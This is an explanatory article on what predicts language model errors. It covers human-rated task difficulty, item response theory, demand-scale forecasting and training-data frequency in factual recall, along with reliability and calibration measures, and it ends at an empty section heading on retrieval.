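# Predicting language model errors: task difficulty, training-data frequency and delegated work

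## What it means for errors to be predictable

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, write code and do office work. They also make mistakes, often where people don't expect them. A model may solve a competition math problem and then miscount the letters in a word. People who rely on these models want to know what predicts the errors. Two candidates are the difficulty of the task and how often the relevant material appeared in the model's training text. Both factors stem from how developers train the models.

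### From training to two predictors

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and have it predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The formula has no term for whether the text is true. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes pretraining as aimed only at the most probable sequence of words.

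The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and developers update the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

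Frequency ought to matter most for facts that nothing else implies, such as a birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also proved a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that appears exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something not in the sample. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably never appear, and the model can only guess those from 365 dates. The bound doesn't apply to a system that answers "I don't know" to everything, but such a system would no longer match the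 text it learned from.

Other answers have to be worked out, and for these the difficulty of the task matters. Kalai and colleagues list several sources of error, including models that fit a task poorly and problems that no feasible computation can solve, such as breaking a secure cipher. Their example of a poor fit is letter counting. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains 2 or 3 Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. The task is hard partly because a model receives tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters.

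No literate adult finds that question hard, so a claim about difficulty has to specify who finds the task difficult. Human difficulty means how hard people find an item, and researchers have to measure whether it predicts model errors. Its effect is hard to separate from that of training-data frequency because rare material is often difficult, so a correlation between errors and one predictor may be partly due to the other.

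### Two models with the same score

"Predictable" can refer to which items (questions or tasks in a test set) fail, whether the same item fails every time, or whether anyone can tell beforehand that it will fail. Errors can be predictable in one of these senses but not another. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund request in three attempts out of five and denies the identical request in the other two. Testing each question only once cannot reveal this inconsistency. They also contrast two equally accurate models, one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and one that fails on a different set in each run.

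Suppose that the patchy model and the erratic model each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly on average. The patchy model always fails on the same 100 questions, which are about the birthdays of obscure people, and answers the rest correctly. The erratic model has a 10% chance of failing on any question, whatever its subject, and each run is independent of the last.

A user of the patchy model can remove every error by looking up the 100 birthdays in a reference work and leaving the other 900 questions to the model. The developer also knows what to repair. With the erratic model, 100 checks catch only about 10 of the 100 errors, however the user picks the questions, and catching them all takes 1,000 checks.

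Repeating the questions reverses the comparison. A user can run the erratic model twice on every question and check only those where the two answers differ. On average, both answers are right for 810 questions, both are wrong for 10, and only one is right for the other 180. About 180 checks therefore reduce the errors from 100 to 10, or to fewer if some of the paired wrong answers also differ from each other. Running the patchy model a second time doesn't help. The method also requires someone to compare the answers before anything depends on them, which is too late once an agent has issued the refund.

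If a model fails on the same 100 questions every time, and those questions share no visible feature, its errors are harder to deal with than random ones. Repeated runs give the same wrong answer, and the user has no rule for setting the bad questions aside. The model is perfectly consistent, but nobody can predict how it will do on a new question.

The shared score of 90% also holds only for the test's mix of questions. A genealogist who asks about obscure birthdays half the time would see an error rate of 50% from the patchy model and still 10% from the erratic one.

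Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as an economic problem and illustrates it with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who tolerates spans of up to 6 metres and cannot see the pylons should therefore stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average looks safe. Someone who can see the pylons can use only the short spans. This would be impossible on a real bridge, but a user can skip a question. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Similarly, a model can improve a great deal on average while the relative difference between its strong and weak areas stays the same.

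### Measures over items and over runs

The error rate over items is the number of failed items divided by the total number of items, which is 100/1,000 = 10% for both models. The error rate over runs is the number of failed runs on a single item divided by the total number of runs on that item, so an item that fails in 2 out of 5 runs has a rate of 40%. The patchy model's error rate over runs is 100% on obscure birthdays and 0% on all other items, while the erratic model's is 10% on every item.

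Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure that picks up the difference. It goes by the name pass^k (read "pass hat k") and gives the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed:

pass^k = θ^k, averaged over tasks,

where θ is a task's probability of success in one run and the runs are independent. With k = 8, the patchy model scores 0.90, because 900 items succeed every time and 100 never do. The erratic model scores 0.9^8, or about 0.43. An older measure, pass@k, gives the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − θ)^k for each task. On that measure the erratic model comes out at practically 1 and the patchy one stays at 0.90. As Yao and colleagues argue, pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the good attempt, while customer service needs pass^k.

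θ can't be observed directly, so pass^k has to be estimated from repeated runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For 4 successes in 5 runs and k = 2, that is 6/10 = 0.60. Squaring the observed success rate instead gives 0.8² = 0.64, a method that slightly overestimates pass^k on average. Larger values of k need many runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses 20 for each of its 507 tasks.

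Real models fall between the two invented ones. In the retail part of τ-bench, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but in all eight runs of a task only about 25% of the time (pass^8). If each task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. If the same tasks had failed on every run, it would have been 61%. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, whose wording also changed between runs.

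### Measures of confidence

Whether a model can signal its own failures is a separate question. The usual approach is to have the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1 for each answer. The outcome y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. To measure it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compute

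calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |success rate − mean confidence|.

If the only group has a mean confidence of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.6, the error is 0.3.

Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures, whatever their absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler reading than its name suggests:

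AUROC = share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence,

with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If the successes have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and the only failure has 0.7, one pair of the two is in the right order and AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score combines the two properties:

Brier score = average of (c − y)².

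Under the Brier score, an answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so higher is better in their results.

For a model with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, three ways of stating confidence give these values:

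| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 60% on right answers, 50% on wrong ones | 0.41 | 1 | 0.169 |
| 99% on right answers, 1% on wrong ones | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |

A flat 90% forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. It is also the best possible forecast for the erratic model before a run, since nothing in the question indicates that the model will fail. The middle row looks poorly calibrated and has the worst Brier score of the three, yet a user who accepted everything above 55% would make no errors. A single score for "knowing what it knows" can therefore mislead. The right measure depends on whether the user needs the probability itself or only a ranking.

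Training also affects calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that minimizing the pretraining loss naturally leads to low calibration error. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. They attribute the persistence of confident errors largely to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than abstaining.

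### Where "jagged" comes from

Writers on AI often call the performance of language models "jagged". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, brought the word into the discussion. The paper reports a field experiment with management consultants; it circulated from September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a co-author, explained the image in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*. He described a fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. The model can do whatever lies inside the wall, but the wall is invisible. For example, a sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words seem about equally hard, but GPT-4 wrote the sonnet well and kept missing the word count. On one task that the team had chosen to lie outside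 the wall, consultants working alone were right 84% of the time, while those using GPT-4 were right only 60–70% of the time.

The term "jagged intelligence" came later. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a July 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. His example was a model that could not identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

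Language models are called "jagged" by comparison with people. In humans, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but in these models it does not, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's score on each task in standard deviations above or below the human average and uses the spread of those values as an index of jaggedness. A model that is equally bad at everything would count as smooth. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The index for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.91. The example is meant only to show the method, and two tasks are far too few to judge either model.

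Jaggedness in this sense concerns which kinds of item fail. A jagged model may or may not fail a given item on every run, and its failures can still be predictable. For example, the patchy model is jagged, but a user who has noticed its trouble with birthdays can predict its errors perfectly. In the same year, Karpathy made the stronger claim that some things work and some fail, "and it’s not always obvious which is which" (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*).

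## How well task difficulty predicts errors

People can usually tell easy items from hard ones, so Karpathy's complaint would not arise if models failed only on hard items. How close models come to this pattern depends on how researchers measure difficulty. They have based their measures on people, on other models' results, and on descriptions of what each item demands, and then compared these measures with models' errors item by item.

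### A large test of human difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of 32 language models with how difficult people find the tasks. The models date from 2020 to 2023 and are now outdated. Ten were OpenAI models, ranging from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten were Meta's LLaMA models and twelve came from the open BLOOM project. Some were base models and others were post-trained. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM base models had a post-trained counterpart with the same pretraining, so the researchers could separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

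For each of five tasks, the researchers chose a feature that tracks people's sense of how hard an item is.

| Task | Items | Feature that stands for human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city |
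| Science questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human difficulty ratings |
| Transforming text or data, such as sorting a patient's drugs | 730 | Length of input and output, and the number of edits between them |

A survey then put all five features on one scale from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of the chance that an average person would fail. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and one 16-letter anagram scores 97. Because the scale is based on expectations rather than measured performance, it suits the question of what a user would predict.

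Zhou and colleagues gave each model every item in 15 natural wordings, with output randomness set to zero. They sorted the roughly 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant category covers refusals, excuses and output that doesn't answer the question.

Models made more errors on items that were harder for humans, and the correlations were high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. But the models also made errors on easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level of any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It had something like a safe region only on the science questions, where its results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

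Post-training also changed how models failed. The earliest GPT models often gave no usable answer. Later models did this less, and GPT-4 almost never did, but wrong answers replaced many of the non-answers. The researchers found only weak and scattered signs that models declined more often as items got harder, as a cautious model would.

Errors on easy items would matter less if people caught them. In a second experiment, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Participants accepted wrong answers rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. On harder items they often accepted wrong answers, although they could recognize that the items were hard.

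Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger, post-trained models had become more capable but less reliable, with no range of difficulty in which a user could safely stop checking their answers. They suspect that developers' goals are responsible, since larger training sets tend to contain more difficult material and post-training has usually penalized answers that hedge. They propose collecting people's expectations of difficulty on a large scale, using them in training, and teaching models when to decline to answer. They think that until this is done, relying on human oversight is hazardous wherever it is critical that the answer is true.

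The study uses "reliable" in a narrow sense. One of its main indicators, "difficulty concordance", depends on how steeply success drops as difficulty rises, so a model that improves only on hard items can score lower. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy items and 10% of hard items right, and its successor gets 90% and 70%. The successor is no worse on either group, but users can predict its errors less well from difficulty.

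The easiest questions are also harder in some tasks than in others. People rated finding the largest city within 27 km of Toronto as the easiest of the three sample questions about cities, yet they put the chance of failure at 92%. If that is typical, errors on the easiest geography questions are weak evidence that models fail where people would succeed. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty values are high in some tasks because most participants were not experts. This objection is weaker for short anagrams, because the GPT models clearly failed on easy ones. But those failures may come from the same trouble with tokens and letters that makes it hard for models to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

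The shift from avoidance to wrong answers also needs qualifying, because much of the avoidance in base models was rambling text that nobody could read as an answer, rather than caution. When post-trained models did avoid a question, they more often gave lack of knowledge as the reason, which the researchers count as progress. The overall fall in avoidance is therefore less troubling than the finding that avoidance hardly rose with difficulty. The study did not include models that reason at length or call on other software, which came later.

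### Word puzzles with newer models

Two later studies compare newer models with people on puzzles, using measured human success instead of expectations. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the Spelling Bee from *The New York Times*. Players get seven letters and have to find as many words as possible, each with at least four letters and containing the centre letter. For 58 puzzles from June and July 2025, the researchers had data from 10,000 solvers per puzzle, showing what share of them found each word. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models with various reasoning settings, for a total of 39 configurations. They counted a valid word missing from the model's list as an error.

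Words that people found easily were easier for models too, but the link was modest. The rank correlation between human difficulty and model misses ranged from 0.28 for the smaller Qwen3 models to 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Squaring these values shows that the two rankings share 8–18% of their variation. Tuck and Verma put the unexplained part at 60–80%, which is lower than the 82–92% the squares imply. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, because a single list either contains a word or doesn't.

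The outliers, words that most people found but the models usually missed, are more informative than the average. About 91% of human solvers found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. For "papa", "illicit" and "annotation", between 84% and 89% of people succeeded, while the models missed 96–98% of the time.

These miss rates pool all 39 configurations. Thirty of those were Qwen3 models, and the best of the thirty found only 23% of the valid words. But weak models don't explain the whole pattern. "Data" was a valid word in five puzzles, so there were 195 attempts to find it, and a miss rate of 93.8% means that 12 succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini therefore found it in at most 12 of their 45 attempts, although the best configuration of each found more than half of all valid words. The human rates may make solvers look somewhat better than they were, since they could consult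 hints such as a list of two-letter beginnings.

Many of the missed words have doubled or repeated letters. Tuck and Verma suspect that models assign low probability to such spellings when no sentence leads up to them, though they did not test this. The words are common in ordinary text, so lack of exposure is an unlikely cause. Word length also affected models much more than people. Human solvers' success rate was 1.3 times as high on four-letter words as on words of seven letters or more, while for models the ratio ranged from 1.5 to over 71.

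If models share difficulties that people do not have, they should agree with one another more than with people. The available correlations do not establish whether they do. The average correlation between models was 0.46, higher than any model's correlation with human solvers, but it compares whole puzzles of about 47 words each, while the human comparison is word by word. Averaging over many words removes noise and raises the correlation. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* suggests that models may share difficulties in another field. The five models answered nearly all questions correctly, but on the hardest ones, models from different developers gave identical wrong answers. Overlapping training data could explain this, but the evidence is indirect.

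The strongest model in these comparisons is GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested it and 24 other models on 200 Dutch puzzles built from Wikipedia. Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, the clues for *advocaat* are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a legal profession. Three Dutch speakers attempted every puzzle, and the models attempted each one six times with the clues in different orders.

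| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All 3 | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Sol did best on the puzzles that people did best on, but it also solved most of the 43 puzzles that all three people had failed. Withholding those 43 puzzles from Sol would avoid about 12 wrong answers but lose about 31 right ones, so a puzzle's difficulty for people no longer predicts that this model will fail on it.

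Task difficulty is still a useful guide to which answers to check. Sol failed on 27.5% of attempts at puzzles that nobody solved and 4.7% of attempts at puzzles that everyone solved, a ratio of almost six. For GPT-4.1 the ratio was just over three. The newer model's errors are therefore more concentrated in the puzzles that people find hard, and slightly more than half of them are on puzzles that nobody solved. However, the drop in success between the easiest and hardest puzzles shrank from 48 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 23 for Sol, so the link looks weaker if it is measured by steepness. Both descriptions are correct, but the ratio is what matters to a user who has time to check a quarter of the answers.

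Three people's attempts at each puzzle give only a rough measure of its difficulty. People solved 54% of the puzzles on average, so even if every puzzle had been equally hard for them, all three would have missed about 19 of the 200 by chance. Some of the 43 "impossible" puzzles are therefore probably of ordinary difficulty. The models may also have benefited from the puzzles' Wikipedia origin, since a simple search program that matched the clues to Wikipedia descriptions got 69% right. Van Noord and Voors inspected the 43 puzzles and could not find a single reason for Sol's advantage.

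The mistakes are also relevant to the older question of declining to answer. In one run, Sol appeared at first to get 28 puzzles wrong. It left only 7 of those blank, each time because it ran out of tokens before settling on a word. The best human solver missed 79 and left 47 blank.

### Difficulty estimated from models' results

Because human difficulty and model difficulty diverge, researchers also estimate difficulty from the models' own successes and failures. The standard tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing tests. It assigns an ability θ to each test-taker and a difficulty b to each item. In a common version, the probability of success is

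P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a is the item's slope. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If the model's ability exceeds the item's difficulty by one unit, so that θ − b = 1, then a slope of a = 1 gives P = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A slope of a = 3 gives 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. One unit on the other side, the values are 27% and 5%. The slope thus says how sharply difficulty predicts errors. Near the midpoint, each small step in difficulty changes P by a/4 times the size of the step, and at a = 0 every item is a coin toss whatever its difficulty.

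Two models with the same score can also differ widely in how well difficulty predicts their errors, because their slopes can differ. If half the items on a test lie one unit below a model's ability and half lie one unit above, the model scores 50% whether its slope is 1 or 3. With a slope of 1, 73% of its errors fall on the harder half, and a forecaster who ranks items by difficulty alone gets an AUROC (the share of success–failure pairs in the right order) of 0.73. With a slope of 3, these figures rise to 95% and 0.95.

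Researchers estimate these quantities by running many models on the same items and finding the values of θ, a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. An item that most models fail gets a high b, even if people find it easy. An item gets a steep slope if strong models almost always pass it and weak ones almost always fail it. If strong models fail about as often as weak ones, the slope is close to zero, and b does little to predict which models will fail.

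The method has a serious limitation for forecasting errors, because a new question has no b until some models have tried it. Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study, makes this point with another team, including Pacchiardi, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They write that most traditional versions of the method can explain results on items already in the test but cannot predict results on new ones. An exception is the linear logistic test model of 1973, in which b depends on features of the item that someone can score beforehand.

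They also object that the estimates depend on which models took part. Adding the same constant to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the values can be interpreted only relative to the group. Human test populations are fairly stable over time, but developers keep replacing their models. In the supplement to a later version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) mention two attempts to use factor analysis, a related statistical method, to find the abilities behind benchmark scores. One found three abilities and the other found a single general one.

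### Difficulty scored from what a task demands

To avoid both problems, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues score each item on fixed scales before any model tries it. Eleven scales cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension or working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. One measures how unusual the item is, and another measures how much work it involves, based on the time a competent person would need. Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three examples for every level. A 19th score gives the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

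For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may score 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o scored 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its scores, five people scored a sample and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

To measure a model's ability on one demand, the researchers then run the model on all the items and plot its success rate against the level of that demand. The plot includes only items on which no other demand has a higher level, so that an error caused by a hard calculation is not mistaken for a lack of chemistry knowledge. The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, it was 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. The model got 62% of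 the items in that plot right. If the test had contained many more items of the top level, the model's average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands gives both a prediction and a reason for it. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale. Averaging across the scales would hide this shortfall. Some scales also predict errors better than others. For example, success drops more steeply with demands on attention than with demands on social science knowledge, so a model's attention score is the better predictor of the two.

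The researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it turns an item's 19 scores into a probability of success. They compared these predictors with two methods that use the question's wording. One uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words, and the other uses a LLaMA model that they fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models.

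| Items to forecast | Demand scores | Word vectors | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from tasks in the forecaster's training data | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from tasks it had not seen | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, demand scores rank successes above failures no better than the fine-tuned model does, but training with them takes four seconds on a laptop chip, while fine-tuning takes 300 hours on a graphics processor. Demand scores have an advantage on new benchmarks. There, the word vectors do slightly worse than chance, presumably because the wording that goes with success in one test does not in another. Demand scores also give better-calibrated probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.04 and 0.12 for the fine-tuned model.

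A forecast with an AUROC of 0.75 is useful but still misses many errors. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15 models, and 0.83 for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a shortage of very hard items. Because o1 got 84% of all the items right and often succeeded even at the top difficulty level, the forecaster had few failures to train on. If they are right, the problem will be worse for newer models unless someone adds harder items and extends the difficulty scales, as they suggest. Mistakes in the benchmarks and in the automatic grading also limit how accurate any forecast can be.

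GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks even under the two rival methods, which do not use the demand scores. This suggests that the demand scores did not predict GPT-4o's errors best simply because GPT-4o assigned them. A more serious concern is that the forecasts use more than difficulty in the ordinary sense. They also use how unusual an item is, which relates to the model's training data, and the chance of a lucky guess, which depends on the answer format. The researchers say that these additions account for an important part of the predictability. They also report that the six most informative scales predict almost as well as all 19.

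Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. *Scales++* (2025) had already used GPT-4o to score benchmark items on 16 of the scales, leaving out unusualness, amount of work and guessing. It uses the scores to choose a small set of items that makes testing cheaper. This is evidence that other researchers can apply the scales, but choosing test items is easier than predicting new models' errors.

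### The same word under each measure

The measures require different information to make a forecast. In the Spelling Bee example, a forecaster using the solvers' success rate would predict that a model will find "data", which would usually be wrong for the models of 2025. Item response theory would rate the word as difficult and correctly predict that a similar model will miss it, but only because 39 configurations had already tried. A much stronger model might find it easily. The demand scales require past results from the model in question, but no earlier attempts at the word itself. They describe items in terms that make sense for people, and none of the 19 scores concerns repeated letters or how a model divides words into tokens. The scales would therefore probably rate "data" as easy too, unless the forecaster had learned from similar word games.

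Human difficulty is often the only measure available to a user with one question and no record of the model's past results. The results on the Dutch puzzles suggest using it to decide which answers to check first, but not assuming that the model will get a hard question wrong. A company that has logged a model's results on thousands of tasks can predict errors better with demand scores, particularly when the next task is unlike the earlier ones. Item response theory is most useful to people who build tests, because it identifies the items on which strong and weak models differ.

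A forecast based only on difficulty makes the same prediction for all items with the same difficulty score. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 4.7% of its attempts at the 57 Dutch puzzles that all three people solved. Those puzzles are equally easy by the human measure, so predicting which of them Sol will miss requires other information.

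## Training-data frequency and errors of factual recall

Two questions can be equally simple and still differ in how often a model gets them right. The birthplaces of Dante and of a forgotten poet of his century can each be given as one place name, but Dante's appears in a great many documents and the other poet's in perhaps one. Training-data frequency may also matter in arithmetic, ciphers and grammar, but its effect is easier to see in factual recall, where there is nothing to work out.

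### How a model learns and loses a fact

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence". If the model gives "Florence" a low probability after "in", training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers), usually only slightly, to make "Florence" more likely there. Another document calls Dante a Florentine, and a third describes his exile from the city of his birth. Training on these differently worded documents adjusts the parameters further. After enough adjustments, the link between Dante and Florence no longer depends on any one sentence, and the model can answer a question worded differently from every document.

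When a fact appears only once in the training data, the model gets one small adjustment for it, tied to one wording. Training then continues on an enormous amount of other text, and because the model doesn't store each fact separately, later adjustments change the same parameters. Further mentions repair the damage for a famous poet such as Dante, but not for a forgotten poet who is mentioned only once. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses rare facts to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, lists both problems among the known causes of loss, calling them "gradient dilution" and "representational interference". It also lists the way models split text into tokens and the compression of models after training.

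A model can also confuse a weakly learned fact with a strongly learned one. Suppose the forgotten poet was named Dante Alberti and was born in Lucca. A question about his birthplace shares the words "Dante", "poet" and "born" with many sentences about Florence. The model might give Florence a probability of 40% and Lucca 15%. If it always outputs the most likely answer, it will answer "Florence" every time. *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a method for answering questions about rare subjects, describes models as prone to such confusion with more popular facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* summarizes research in which the error rate rose with the logarithm of the popular fact's popularity.

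### Counting documents and page views

Two studies of models from 2022 and earlier established the link between frequency and recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents in the training data itself. They used software to identify the main person, place or thing in each question and in its answer, using questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They then counted the training documents that mentioned both, for example both Dante and Florence. They read 300 of the matching documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 30 documents may therefore mean about 10 exposures to the fact.

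The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 matching documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in matching documents. The number of documents that mentioned the question's subject also predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, so frequent mentions of a subject help little if the documents leave out the fact in question.

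To check whether rare questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues examined people's accuracy on Natural Questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, but they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The comparison shows that rare questions are not confusing or hard to look up, but not that people would remember the answers.

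The researchers also tested for a causal effect by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they sampled 100 questions from each tenfold range of document counts and deleted all the matching documents, which removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few. Training on less text made the second model slightly weaker in general, which may explain a small part of the drop. Because the experiment reduced the count for every sampled question to zero, it shows that the documents matter but not what would happen if a fact went from 1,000 documents to 10.

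Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is much easier to obtain, monthly Wikipedia page views for the subject of the question. It requires no access to the training text, which OpenAI had not released for GPT-3. They used the public database Wikidata to generate PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, and tested ten models on it. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and answering correctly was about 0.1 for one of the smallest models and 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model.

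The link between frequency and accuracy was weak or absent for facts that a model can guess. Models did well at naming a subject's country whether or not the subject was popular, probably because the name often suggests the country. When asked for a colour, they often answered "red". Frequency is therefore a better predictor of errors on questions such as who directed a film, where the title doesn't suggest the answer.

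The two teams disagree about how much larger models help with rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the best GPT-3 model scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues conclude that size mainly helps with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues call size highly beneficial for rare facts too, because accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The findings are compatible because, on a logarithmic trend, each further gain requires multiplying the model's size again. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolate that matching human accuracy on rare questions would take more than 10^18 parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had, although their introduction gives the figure as 10^15. Both figures are too far beyond the data to serve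 as forecasts, but the two teams agree that making models larger would not soon solve the problem on its own.

Adding more text of the same kind wouldn't much improve recall of rare facts, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared how often five text collections covered the facts behind the TriviaQA questions, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections.

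### What retrieval changed

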